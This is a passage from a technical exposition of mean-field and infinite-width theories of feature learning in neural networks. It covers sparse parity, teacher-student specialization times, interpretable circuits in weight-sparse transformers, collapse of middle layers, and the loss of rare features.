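In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues tested an averaged theory on sparse parity, a task that produces strong specialization. Every input is a list of random entries, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of a few of them. The researchers used 35 entries, of which four mattered. Knowing three of the four gives no information about the answer, so the network has to find the right four among 52,360 combinations.

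The network had one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and the multiplier $1/\sqrt N$. At infinite width it would reduce to kernel regression, so any feature learning comes from its finite width. Göring and colleagues trained it with weight decay and added noise, so its final weights follow a Bayesian posterior, as in Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's theory of modular addition.

The squared error contains a product for every pair of neurons, and with 512 neurons there are 130,816 pairs. The distribution of one neuron's weights therefore depends on the weights of all the others. The factorized approximation removes this dependence by replacing the actual output of the network with its average, $F(x)$. Every neuron is then an independent draw from the same distribution $p(a,w)$, which is proportional to $e^{-S(a,w)}$, where

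$$S(a,w)=\frac{a^2}{2\sigma_a^2}+\frac{d\,|w|^2}{2\sigma_w^2}+\frac{a^2}{2\kappa^2N}\,\frac1P\sum_\mu\phi(w\cdot x_\mu)^2+\frac{a}{\kappa^2\sqrt N}\,\frac1P\sum_\mu e_\mu\,\phi(w\cdot x_\mu)$$

Here $P$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of input entries, $\kappa$ the strength of the noise, and $e_\mu=F(x_\mu)-y_\mu$ the remaining error. As in Rubin and colleagues' formula, a neuron is more probable if its weights are small ($\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_w$ set how much weight size matters) and if it reduces the remaining error. The third term penalizes the square of the neuron's own contribution to the output.

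The average output has to agree with the distribution that it produces:

$$F(x)=\sqrt N\int a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\,p(a,w)\,da\,dw$$

As with the DMFT equations, one alternates between $F$ and the distribution until they agree.

With few examples, the solution has almost no alignment with the parity. At a critical number of examples the alignment rises abruptly, as it does in trained networks, while the kernel theory predicts only a smooth rise. Göring and colleagues call the prediction of the onset semi-quantitative, because the predicted boundary between learning and not learning is shifted and too diffuse. The discrepancy is larger after the onset, where the error of the trained networks falls much faster than predicted.

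The trained weights suggest why. Only nine of the 512 neurons had become strongly correlated with the target. In these nine, the weights on the four relevant inputs were far larger than those on the other 31. Most of the remaining neurons had stayed near their initial state.

Göring and colleagues explain this by a self-reinforcing process. All neurons respond to the same errors, but those that happen to start out better aligned receive larger updates, which align them further. As these neurons improve, the shared errors shrink, and weight decay comes to dominate in the neurons that lag behind. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis because their theory describes trained networks, not the training itself.

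### A variance for each input

The second term of $S$ penalizes the weights on all 35 inputs equally. Göring and colleagues replaced it with $\tfrac12\sum_j\rho_jw_j^2$, so that each input $j$ has its own penalty $\rho_j$, the inverse of a variance that the theory learns from the data. This technique, automatic relevance determination, is an old one in Bayesian statistics. The penalty has to satisfy

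$$\rho_j=\frac{\alpha_0+N/2}{\alpha_0/d+(N/2)\,\langle w_j^2\rangle}$$

where $\langle w_j^2\rangle$ is the average squared weight on input $j$, and the constant $\alpha_0$, which they set to 4, matters little at this width.

$\langle w_j^2\rangle$ starts at 1/35 for every input, giving a penalty of 35. If the average for a relevant input rises to 0.5, its penalty falls to about 2, and the weights on it can grow further. If the average for an irrelevant input falls to 0.01, its penalty rises to about 97 and pushes those weights closer to zero. Small differences between inputs therefore grow, much as in the hypothesis about training.

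The repaired theory fits much better. Göring and colleagues compared it with trained networks at ten data-set sizes, from 10 to 10,000 examples, and seven noise levels. It closely reproduced the position and sharpness of the boundary between high and low error. It also reproduced a surprising effect seen in the trained networks, where moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed. Its distribution of single-neuron alignments had the long tails that the original theory lacked.

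They also proved that, if data is unlimited and the relevant inputs already have a slight advantage, learning begins when the noise variance $\kappa^2$ falls below a critical value. In the original theory this value is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it shrinks as irrelevant inputs are added, while in the repaired theory it depends only on the number of relevant inputs. Leaving constants aside, the two values differ by a factor of about 6 with 35 inputs and about 60 with 3,500.

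The repair suits tasks in which a few individual inputs matter. Göring and colleagues also applied it to a task with a single relevant direction, but that direction involved only two of the 18 inputs. If it had been spread evenly over all 18, penalizing each input separately would not have singled out any of them. They acknowledge that the method may work best on sparse tasks, and leave deeper networks and less sparse representations to future work.

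### Was the distribution at fault?

The original theory failed because the distribution it produced was too uniform. Göring and colleagues also blame homogeneity, but they argue that it arises because the theory draws all neurons from the same distribution, which pushes them all to align in the same average way. Neurons drawn from one distribution can still differ. A distribution with 98 percent of its mass near the initial state and 2 percent in a distant cluster would give about nine specialized neurons out of 512. The repaired theory still draws every neuron independently from a single distribution, so that choice did not cause the failure.

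The formula for $S$ suggests that this uniformity comes partly from assuming independence. Suppose nine specialized neurons each supply a ninth of the correct output. In a trained network, their contributions add up correctly because the neurons have adjusted to one another. If the neurons were independent draws, the number of specialized ones would vary by about three from network to network, and the output would typically be wrong by a third.

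The factorized approximation penalizes such fluctuations through the third term of $S$, which acts on each neuron's own contribution. The squares of nine contributions of 1/9 add up to 1/9, while those of 512 contributions of 1/512 add up to only 1/512. The approximation is therefore biased toward spreading the feature over many neurons, even though the real network does well with nine. In the mean-field limit, this bias would disappear if a fixed fraction of the neurons carried the feature, because each contribution would be of order $1/N$ and the fluctuations would average out.

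Göring and colleagues added the learnable variances to produce the long tails they had observed. The variances do not come from the trained network, which had the same weight penalty on every input, and they do not restore the missing coordination between neurons. The good fit is evidence that one distribution can describe a layer with a few specialized neurons, but weaker evidence that a theory could have predicted this distribution without those observations.

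The parity test is therefore weak support for the claim that mean-field theories keep only averages, because the theory tracked an entire distribution over neurons, even though that distribution was wrong.

### When two averages are enough

Zhou and colleagues tested a stronger simplification, in which a few order parameters replace the distribution of neurons. They used the teacher and student of Saad and Solla, but gave each network $k$ hidden neurons, with $k$ growing in proportion to the input dimension $d$, so the number of features to be learned also grows. The mean-field limit does not simplify this problem much, because its neuron distribution is defined on a space with as many dimensions as the input.

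Both networks multiply their output by $1/\sqrt k$, as in the kernel limit. Features can still form because the number of training steps grows with the width, whereas the kernel limit holds the training time fixed.

A student and a teacher with 1,000 neurons each have a million overlaps $\Omega_{ij}$ between them. Zhou and colleagues describe the distribution of these overlaps by its moments,

$$Q_p=\frac1k\sum_{i,j}\Omega_{ij}^{\,p}$$

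and define similar moments for the overlaps within each network. They also split the activation function into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another on Gaussian inputs. The loss then splits in the same way:

$$L=\sum_{\ell\ge1}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\Big(Q_\ell^{\text{teacher}}-2Q_\ell+Q_\ell^{\text{student}}\Big)$$

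where $\mu_\ell$ is the strength of the part of degree $\ell$. The first moments determine how well the student has learned the teacher's linear part, the second moments do the same for the quadratic part, and so on.

Training goes through these parts in order. At each step, $Q_1$ changes by

$$\Delta Q_1=\frac{2\eta\mu_1^2}{d}\big(Q_1^{\text{teacher}}-Q_1\big)$$

so the gap closes by the same fraction every time, and the student learns the linear part in about $d/\eta$ steps. The quadratic part takes about $d^2/\eta$ steps. Its equations involve products of many overlaps, and to evaluate these Zhou and colleagues assume that the overlaps follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The first two moments then determine all the others, so a handful of equations describes the student. They call this assumption Gaussian closure. Histograms of the overlaps in simulated networks support it for the early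 part of training.

With a purely quadratic activation function, the closed equations matched the simulated loss down to zero in a network with 400 neurons and 100 inputs. With the rectifier and two smooth activation functions, ELU and tanh, they matched the loss until it reached a plateau. At the plateau, the student has learned the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. Zhou and colleagues note that a kernel method would learn the same approximation from a number of examples proportional to $d^2$.

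By then, no student neuron has aligned with a particular teacher neuron, because the quadratic part doesn't determine individual neurons. Suppose two teacher neurons respond to an input with the values $A$ and $B$. Two student neurons that respond with $(A+B)/\sqrt2$ and $(A-B)/\sqrt2$ produce the same sum of squares, $A^2+B^2$, although each mixes both teacher neurons. But if $A=1$ and $B=0$, the teacher's cubes add up to 1 and the student's to only 0.71. Training therefore favors separating the features only once the student begins to learn the cubic part or a higher one.

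### How long until neurons specialize?

The time to specialization depends on $r$, the lowest degree above two that occurs in the activation function. Tanh and ELU have a cubic part, so $r=3$. ReLU has only even parts beyond the linear one, so $r=4$.

On the plateau, a typical overlap between a student neuron and a teacher neuron is of order $1/\sqrt k$. But each student neuron has $k$ teacher neurons to match, and its largest overlap is of order $\sqrt{(\log k)/k}$. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this largest overlap $\omega$ grows at a rate proportional to

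$$\frac{\eta}{kd}\,\omega^{\,r-1}$$

Doubling the overlap makes it grow four times as fast when $r=3$ and eight times as fast when $r=4$. Nearly all the waiting happens while the overlap is small, and higher values of $r$ make that stage much longer. With a fixed learning rate, specialization takes a number of steps proportional to

$$\frac{k^{1+r/2}}{(\log k)^{(r-2)/2}}$$

This calculation ignores the noise from learning one example at a time, which tends to wear the overlap down. To keep the noise from winning, the learning rate has to shrink as the networks grow. With the largest rate that the estimate allows, the time becomes proportional to

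$$\frac{k^r}{(\log k)^{r-2}}$$

At $k=1{,}000$, ignoring constants, this is about 145 million steps for $r=3$ and 21 billion for $r=4$, about 145 times as many. Each step uses a new example, so the amount of data grows by the same factor. At a fixed learning rate, the factor is only about 12. By comparison, a single student neuron learning from a single teacher neuron needs about $d^{r-1}$ examples, ignoring logarithms. The extra factor of $k$ arises because the student has to pick out one teacher neuron from the combined output of all $k$.

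Zhou and colleagues tested the fixed-rate formula on networks with up to 560 neurons and as many inputs, trained at a learning rate of 0.1. They recorded when the alignment between individual neurons first departed from the Gaussian prediction, and these times followed the formula closely for values of $r$ from 3 to 6. The derivation assumes that the influence of the other neurons does not, on average, cancel the growth of the overlap, and a separate numerical check supported this assumption.

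The fixed-rate formula worked surprisingly well, since the noise estimate implies that a rate of 0.1 should have been too high. Zhou and colleagues propose an explanation they call quadratic shielding. Much of the noise disturbs the linear and quadratic parts, which the student has already learned and quickly relearns, so these disturbances do not accumulate. To test this, they started 16 copies of a student from the same weights and gave each one different examples. The copies' overlaps drifted apart quickly at first and then more slowly, as the explanation predicts. For the rectifier, they estimate that shielding shortens the time to specialization by a factor of about 75 if one raises the learning rate accordingly. The comparison between $r=3$ and $r=4$ ignores constants, so it leaves out factors of this size.

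### After the closure fails

At specialization, the histogram of overlaps splits into a Gaussian bulk and outliers. At most a few thousand of the million overlaps between two networks of 1,000 neurons each are outliers, but they represent the features. The first two moments no longer determine the higher ones, which now grow together and affect one another. Zhou and colleagues found no small set of equations that describes this stage and leave open whether one exists.

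They did find one for students that start with partial knowledge of the teacher. Five order parameters then reproduce all of training: the four from the early stage and the average overlap of matched neurons. But in the experiment they show, the noise added to the teacher's weights implies that each student neuron began with an overlap of about 0.9 with its own teacher neuron. The five equations describe how matched neurons improve, but not how they become matched.

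For the rectifier, the late-stage equations also allow any proportion of student neurons to point in exactly the opposite direction from their teacher neuron. This reversal can happen because the part of degree four is the same for a neuron with weights $w$ and one with weights $-w$. The reversed neurons' outgoing weights are fixed and can't compensate, so the student never matches the teacher perfectly. The proportion of reversed neurons depends on the initial weights and on how specialization unfolded. It affects the network's error, but the averages from before specialization do not predict it.

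In this model, the objection to averages is correct for descriptions that rely on a few order parameters. Such a description is accurate while the student learns only what a kernel method could learn, and it can predict roughly when that period will end, but it fails when individual neurons acquire features. The objection doesn't apply to the full distribution of overlaps, which remains well defined throughout training and includes the outliers as well as the bulk. However, we lack a manageable set of equations for how that distribution changes during specialization.

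## What becomes of a circuit that runs through several layers?

Zhou and colleagues' networks have one hidden layer. In a deeper network, a theory could correctly describe the distribution of neurons in every layer and still not capture how neurons in different layers are connected. Hayek's complaint about ignored connections is strongest in this case.

### A circuit with nine connections

Interpretability researchers try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a set of nodes connected by edges. A node is a single neuron or a single channel. A channel is one of the numbers that a transformer carries from layer to layer or uses in its attention layers, which copy information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An edge is one nonzero weight.

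Almost all the weights in an ordinary, or dense, transformer are nonzero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in such a network has thousands of connections and usually seems to do many different jobs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained networks with only a few connections per neuron. Their models resemble GPT-2, an early language model, and learned from Python code. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, usually over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had only about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

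To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They then gave each node a switch, and trained the switches to keep the error on one task low with as few nodes as possible. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation over the training text, so it can't pass on anything about the current input. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the same procedure found in a dense model with the same overall performance.

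One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine edges, closes Python strings with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened them. In an early layer, one neuron is active for either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

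Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

The circuits still perform their tasks when every other node is frozen at its average, and freezing only a circuit's own nodes severely harms performance. But the researchers acknowledge that this is an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the model really does. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, and OpenAI notes that large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

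### What training does to one connection

A circuit in the feature-learning limit looks very different. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's scaling, neuron $i$ in one hidden layer multiplies the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer below by $W_{ij}/\sqrt N$. Call this number $M_{ij}$, the strength of the connection. It starts as a random number of size $1/\sqrt N$. For a short stretch of training on a single example, their formula for the trained weights gives the change

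$$\Delta M_{ij}=\frac{c}{N}\,g_i\,\phi_j$$

where $g_i$ is the backward signal of the neuron above, $\phi_j$ is the activation of the neuron below, and $c$ combines the error, the length of training and the strength of feature learning. None of these three factors depends on the width, so the change has size $1/N$. With 1,024 neurons per layer, a connection starts at about 0.031 and changes by about 0.001.

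Real training adds up many such products, one for every example and step. The sum is larger, but for a fixed amount of training its size relative to the starting weight still falls as $1/\sqrt N$. A single trained weight in a wide network is therefore close to its random starting value.

To see how such small changes can matter, add up their effect on neuron $i$ when the network sees the same example again:

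$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Delta M_{ij}\,\phi_j=c\,g_i\cdot\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi_j^2$$

Every term in the last sum is a square, so the terms don't cancel. The average squared activation is of order one, and so is the change in the neuron's preactivation. For a different input with activations $\phi'_j$, the squares become products $\phi_j\phi'_j$, so the change carries over to the extent that the two inputs activate the same neurons. These averages are entries of the activation kernel that DMFT tracks.

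Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel. For 1,024 neurons with activations of about 1, the sizes are roughly as follows:

| | One connection | Combined effect on a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.031 | 1 |
| Learned changes, aligned with the activations | 0.001 | 1 |
| Changes of the same size with random signs | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) conclude in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* that scaling up a network requires controlling the spectral norm of its weight matrices rather than the size of individual weights. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a list of activations. For feature learning between layers of equal width, both the weight matrix and its updates should have a spectral norm of order one. In layers 1,000 units wide, a learned update that is the outer product of two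 lists and whose entries are all 0.001 or −0.001 has a norm of 1, while a matrix with the same entries in random order has a norm of about 0.06.

The argument applies only to connections between hidden layers. The weights connecting a neuron to the network's input or output move by amounts comparable to their starting size. A network with one hidden layer has no other weights, which helps explain why researchers could see a cosine wave in a single neuron's weights in the networks that learned modular addition.

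### Coupling between types of neuron

Suppose a wide dense network has to close quoted strings, and one of its hidden layers has 1,024 neurons. After a single quote, 256 of these neurons, called type S, have an activation of 1. Another 256, called type D, have an activation of 1 after a double quote, and all the other neurons stay at 0. In the next layer, neurons of type C raise the probability of a closing single quote. Training on both kinds of string strengthens every connection from S to C, say by 4/1,024, or about 0.004, and weakens every connection from D to C by the same amount.

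The learned changes add $256\times 4/1{,}024=1$ to the preactivation of each C neuron after a single quote and subtract 1 after a double quote. Deleting one of the 256 connections from S would reduce the size of this contribution from 1 to 0.996. The random starting weights contribute about 0.5 in either direction, but this part differs from one C neuron to the next, so averaging over 256 of them shrinks it to about 0.03, while the learned part stays at 1.

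The circuit has survived as two numbers, the couplings from S to C and from D to C. An investigator can measure them even though the individual connections look random. The learned part of a single connection is about an eighth as large as its random part. Averaging over all 65,536 connections from S to C shrinks the random part until the learned part is about 32 times as large.

DMFT has a separate distribution for each layer, but it still gives part of the link between S and C. The learned change in a connection depends only on the errors, the activation history of one neuron and the backward-signal history of the other. A solution of the theory contains all of these, so one can sample a neuron from each of two neighboring layers and calculate the learned part of the connection between neurons with those histories. The random part remains unknown, and it supplies a comparable share of each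 neuron's input. The theory also gives histories without descriptions, so someone has to notice that the S neurons respond to single quotes.

There is some evidence that dense networks contain spread-out versions of the circuits in sparse ones. In the bracket experiment, the dense model failed on the same long lists as the sparse one, so it may well be averaging over the text in the same way, though other methods of counting could have this weakness too. Gao and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They took text containing a double quote, changed one channel of the sparse model to the value it has for a single quote, and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment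 with a different task had a weaker effect.

So one channel in the sparse model corresponds to a pattern of activations in the dense model that can control the same decision. The researchers call these results preliminary. They had also trained the sparse model to match the dense one. The experiment tests what the dense model represents at one point, not which connections produce that representation.

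### Weights as a function of two labels

As with the S, D and C neurons, we can describe wiring without listing individual neurons by giving each neuron a label and letting the weight between two neurons depend on their labels. Nguyen and Pham (2020) turned this idea into a general theory, which they call a neuronal embedding, in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*.

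Each layer has a fixed set of labels with a probability for each. The labels can be anything: words such as S and D, numbers, or points in a space. The weights between two layers form a function $w(c,c')$ of the label $c$ of the lower neuron and the label $c'$ of the upper one. If $H(x,c)$ is the preactivation of a neuron with label $c$ on input $x$, then in the next layer

$$H'(x,c')=\text{mean}_c\big[w(c,c')\,\phi(H(x,c))\big]+b(c')$$

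where the average runs over the labels of the lower layer and $b(c')$ is the bias, an adjustable constant that the neuron adds to its input. The labels stay the same throughout training and only the functions $w$ and $b$ change. With ordinary gradient descent, $w(c,c')$ changes at a rate given by the backward signal at $c'$ times the activation at $c$, averaged over the data. This is the same product as before, with labels in place of neuron numbers.

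A function of two labels, unlike a distribution over a neuron's incoming weights, doesn't need more dimensions as the network grows. Nguyen and Pham prove that a wide network stays close to the infinite one over any fixed training time if one draws a label for each neuron at random and reads the starting weights off $w$. Their bounds essentially require only that the narrowest layer be wide.

The framework also contains every finite network exactly, apart from the difference between discrete training steps and continuous time. If the labels are the numbers 1 to $N$, each with probability $1/N$, then $w$ is the ordinary table of weights. Hayek's complaint therefore doesn't apply to this description, because it consists of relations between elements. The initial weights and their scaling determine what the infinite-width limit may discard.

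### When the middle layers collapse

Nguyen and Pham multiply the sum in every layer by $1/N$ and raise the learning rates to compensate. They prove that in a network with at least three hidden layers, all the neurons within each hidden layer except the first and the last end up computing the same function. This holds when the initial weights are independent random draws, which is the usual choice, and all the neurons in a layer start with the same bias.

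In a network with three hidden layers, each neuron in the middle layer receives an average over all the neurons in the first layer, with independent random weights. By the law of large numbers, this average is practically the same for every middle neuron. With 1,024 neurons the differences are about 0.03, and they vanish as the width grows. The backward signal to each middle neuron is also an average with independent random weights, so it is the same for all of them too. Because the middle neurons receive the same signals from both sides, they all change in the same way and never become different from one another.

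The collapse doesn't affect the first hidden layer, whose neurons have different input weights that don't average out, or the last, whose neurons have different output weights. A network with only two hidden layers has no layers between these, so the collapse requires at least three. If the initial biases vary, neurons in the middle layers can differ, but only according to their own initial biases.

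With four or more hidden layers, the weights between two middle layers also change in unison. Nguyen and Pham show that, without a penalty on large weights, they all shift by the same amount, so training effectively adjusts a single number for the whole matrix. No circuit with different types of neuron can form there. Whatever the first layer learns about the input must pass through a layer that computes a single function, however many neurons that layer has.

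The charge of mere averaging is correct for this scaling and initialization, but the averaging results from a choice that theorists can change. With Bordelon and Pehlevan's multiplier of $1/\sqrt N$ between hidden layers, or with the equivalent µP scaling, the random initial weights no longer average out. Each neuron receives its own random input of order one, so neurons in the same layer differ from the start and can learn different things. The random weights that create these differences also hide the learned changes in a single connection.

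Nguyen and Pham found another solution that retains the factor $1/N$. They start the network with correlated weights that vary richly with the labels on both sides of a connection. They call this property bidirectional diversity and show that training preserves it. Under further assumptions, including that training converges in a suitable sense, they prove that networks of any depth reach the lowest possible loss. They also report that other researchers kept the layers diverse by adding a shortcut from the first hidden layer to the second-last layer.

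### Circuits too small for the limit

The S, D and C neurons each made up a quarter of a layer, whereas the circuits in OpenAI's sparse models contain a handful of nodes. Suppose a circuit ends in $k$ neurons of the last hidden layer, each with activations and outgoing weights of about 1 in size. Since the output is multiplied by $1/N$, these neurons contribute at most about $k/N$ to it. For 12 neurons out of 1,024 that is 0.012, and for 12 out of 102,400 it is 0.00012. If the signal also has to pass through only a few neurons in an earlier layer, the contribution is smaller still in a wide enough network. Either way, it vanishes as $N$ goes to infinity.

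A few neurons can still determine the output if their weights are very large. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's rectifier networks, three outliers do this with weights that grow as $\sqrt N$, but the theory describes the end result of Bayesian training. Under gradient descent with the mean-field scaling, neurons move at speeds that don't depend on the width $N$, so their weights can't grow as $\sqrt N$ in a fixed training time.

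Nguyen and Pham's theorem on identical neurons allows a few exceptions in a finite network, because it bounds an average over the whole layer. If 12 of 1,024 neurons differed from the rest by 1, the root-mean-square difference would be only about 0.11. The theorem implies that a neuron picked at random will almost certainly behave like the others, and that the exceptions affect the output less and less as the width grows.

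OpenAI's sparse networks clearly lie outside the limit, because switching off a few nodes ruins their performance on a task. They also don't meet the theory's assumptions, since an average over a few dozen inputs isn't predictable the way an average over thousands is. The training procedure differs as well, because whether a connection survives a step depends on how its weight ranks among the others in the matrix.

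The scaling argument suggests why single connections become readable in such networks. If a neuron has $m$ incoming connections instead of $N$, the starting weights have size $1/\sqrt m$ and the learned changes have size $1/m$. A learned change is then about a thirtieth of the starting weight with 1,024 connections, nearly a fifth with 30, and half with four. This is only a rough guide, because the argument relies on averages that are unreliable over so few connections.

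*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found the expected difference between sparse and dense transformers. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have explanations of their own, far more than in dense models. But it gives another reason why dense weights are hard to interpret: the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Both explanations could be true, and comparing sparse and dense models can't separate them.

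When Gao and colleagues widened a sparse model without increasing its total number of nonzero weights, its circuits became smaller and its performance improved. In the mean-field limit, by contrast, every neuron keeps all its connections, and a circuit that matters has to include more neurons as the network gets wider. The finding that a dense model's circuits are 16 times larger than a sparse model's is weak evidence for this prediction, because it compares only one model of each kind. A better test would be to train dense networks of increasing width on the same data and measure whether the number of neurons needed for a task grows in proportion to the width.

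## Are rare features lost?

A circuit of a dozen neurons disappears from the mean-field limit because its share of the neurons shrinks to zero as the network widens. A feature can also be rare without its share shrinking. For example, one neuron in 1,000 may carry it at any width, or it may be active on only a few inputs. Width affects whether a network has the neurons for a feature, and the data and training time affect whether those neurons receive enough signal to learn it.

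### Features with few neurons

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of randomly initialized neurons would grow into a particular feature during training. A network of $N$ neurons has none of them with probability

$$(1-p)^N$$

For $p=0.001$, the probability that a network has no such neurons is 60 percent at a width of 512 and 1.7 percent at a width of 4,096. In the infinitely wide network, they make up exactly 0.1 percent of all neurons. The limit therefore keeps the feature, which is an error when the actual network lacks it.

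With many such features, even a fairly wide network is likely to miss some. If there are 100 of them, a network of 4,096 neurons misses 1.7 on average, and the chance of missing at least one is 81 percent if the misses are independent. The random initial weights determine which features are missed, as they do for the missing frequencies in modular addition.

*Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) describes a case in which neurons that no real network contains change the course of training. The network must find one relevant direction in $d$ dimensions. A neuron's alignment is the cosine of the angle between its incoming weights and that direction, and it typically starts at about $1/\sqrt d$. If the lowest-degree part of the target has degree $k > 2$, neurons that start with a typical alignment take time proportional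 to $d^{(k-2)/2}$ to find the direction.

The infinite network can learn faster if its activation function is homogeneous, like the rectifier, and nothing limits the length of the weights. A fraction of roughly $e^{-d^{(k-2)/k}}$ of its neurons start with an alignment above $d^{-1/k}$. Training can amplify these few neurons exponentially until they dominate the output. This takes a time proportional to $d^{(k-2)/k}$.

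Ignoring constants, with $k=4$ and $d=10{,}000$, the shortcut takes 100 units of time instead of 10,000. But it depends on about one neuron in $10^{43}$, so the limit would badly underestimate how long a real network needs. The same can happen if the outgoing weights can grow without bound. Fixing the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector and leaving the outgoing weights untrained removes the shortcut.

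### Starting far from a feature

In high dimensions, every feature seems to be thinly represented. In 100 dimensions, only about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of a given direction, and even the closest of 4,096 neurons typically starts about 70 degrees away. If neurons had to start within 60 degrees of a feature to learn it, practically no finite network would learn anything in 100 dimensions.

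Finite networks can learn such features because training enlarges small alignments. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, give a simple example with one neuron, one relevant direction and an activation function of degree four. Let $q$ be the square of the neuron's alignment, and $a$ the strength with which the feature affects the target. While $q$ is small, it approximately follows

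$$\frac{dq}{dt}=8a\,q^2,\qquad q(t)=\frac{1}{1/q(0)-8at}$$

In 100 dimensions, $q$ typically starts at about 0.01. With $a=1$, the neuron finds the direction after about 12.5 units of time. Halfway through, $q$ has only doubled to 0.02, and 90 percent of the way through it has reached 0.1, so almost all the visible learning happens in the last tenth of the time. A neuron that starts 70 degrees from the direction takes only about a twelfth as long.

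A neuron that starts far from a feature can therefore still reach it, but takes longer. Chizat and Bach's guarantee for the infinite network requires initial neurons in every direction. No finite network has these, but it can often do without them. The $p$ in the earlier calculation has to be the fraction of neurons that would eventually reach a feature, which can be far larger than the fraction that start near it.

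A more general result also suggests that the infinite-width limit does not rely on an impossibly large number of neurons. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for Bayesian networks of fixed depth in the mean-field scaling, an infinitely wide network can learn a target from a polynomial number of examples if and only if some network of polynomial width can compute that target with vanishing error. Here, "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs $d$, such as $d^3$.

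In a network with one hidden layer, copying every neuron a thousand times leaves an average over neurons unchanged, so a wider network can compute whatever a narrower one can. More surprisingly, having infinitely many neurons doesn't extend the range of targets that the network can learn from a reasonable amount of data.

This is consistent with the shortcut that Glasgow, Wu and Bruna describe. The shortcut occurs in gradient descent rather than Bayesian training, and with $k=4$ it reduces the time from order $d$ to order $\sqrt d$, both of which count as polynomial. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that finite and infinite networks learn equally fast.

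Having every possible neuron at the start doesn't guarantee timely learning either. Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, studied networks with one hidden layer in the mean-field scaling. They proved that for some targets with $r$ continuous derivatives, where $r$ is less than $d/2$, the squared error can't fall faster than

$$t^{-4r/(d-2r)}$$

With 100 inputs and $r=2$, the exponent is $-1/12$, so halving the error requires about 4,000 times as much training time. The result holds for any amount of training data and any width, including infinite width, because these targets require very large weights and gradient descent enlarges weights only slowly. However, Na and Yang's proof concerns the worst cases among smooth functions, so it doesn't show that features of practical interest are this hard to learn.

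A network can also fail to learn a component of the target simply because its activation function lacks that component. Berthier and colleagues study networks whose incoming weights have a fixed length. If the activation function has no cubic part, these networks never learn the cubic part of the target, however wide they are or however long they train. The mean-field theory correctly predicts this failure.

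### Features that matter on few inputs

Suppose that a feature matters on 1 input in 10,000, and that a network without it has a squared error of 1 on those inputs. The missing feature then adds 0.0001 to the average loss. If the total loss is 0.01, a theory that wrongly predicted that the network had learned the feature would give 0.0099, a difference too small to notice on a plot. Researchers often test mean-field theories by comparing predicted and measured loss curves, but a close match is weak evidence that a theory is right about such a rare feature.

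The equations don't discard rarely active features. A neuron's velocity contains a separate term for the error on each training example, and the DMFT kernels have separate entries for each example. Averaging over neurons therefore doesn't mix rare inputs with common ones.

In practice, rare features can be lost because researchers can solve the equations for only a few examples. Bordelon and Pehlevan's solution for a deep network used ten images. If a feature matters on one input in 10,000, the chance that a random sample includes such an input is 0.1 percent for ten inputs and about 10 percent for 1,000. A training set of 50,000 would contain five on average. A solution can thus be exact for a small sample and still omit a feature that the network would learn from the full training set.

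Rare features also receive a weak training signal. Suppose a feature matters on one in 10,000 inputs, and a neuron has an activation of 1 on those inputs and 0 on all others. The training signal for the neuron's outgoing weight is the error times the activation, averaged over all inputs. If the error on the relevant inputs is initially 1, this average starts at 0.0001. It would start at 1 if the feature mattered on every input, with the same error and activation. Other things being equal, the network would take about 10,000 times as long to learn the rare feature.

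This delay matters because the standard guarantees for the mean-field limit, including the proof with imaginary twins, weaken exponentially with training time. According to Glasgow and colleagues, the usual bound on the squared difference between the outputs of the finite and infinite networks is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{T}}{N}$$

where $T$ is the training time in suitable units. Taking the constant of proportionality as 1, a guarantee of 0.01 at $T=5$ requires about 15,000 neurons. At $T=50$ it requires about $5\times10^{23}$.

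These figures come from the proofs, not from measurements of any network. The proofs give an upper bound on the error. The actual error may be far smaller, because the proofs allow for deviations that grow at the fastest possible rate throughout training.

### How deviations grow over long training

Glasgow and colleagues replaced this worst case with a more careful calculation. Consider again a neuron with a small alignment $\alpha$ to the relevant direction. In suitable units of time, its alignment grows as

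$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx\alpha^{k-1}$$

Now let $\delta$ be a small deviation between the neuron in the finite network and its counterpart in the infinite one. Differentiating the right-hand side shows how fast the deviation grows:

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx(k-1)\,\alpha^{k-2}\,\delta$$

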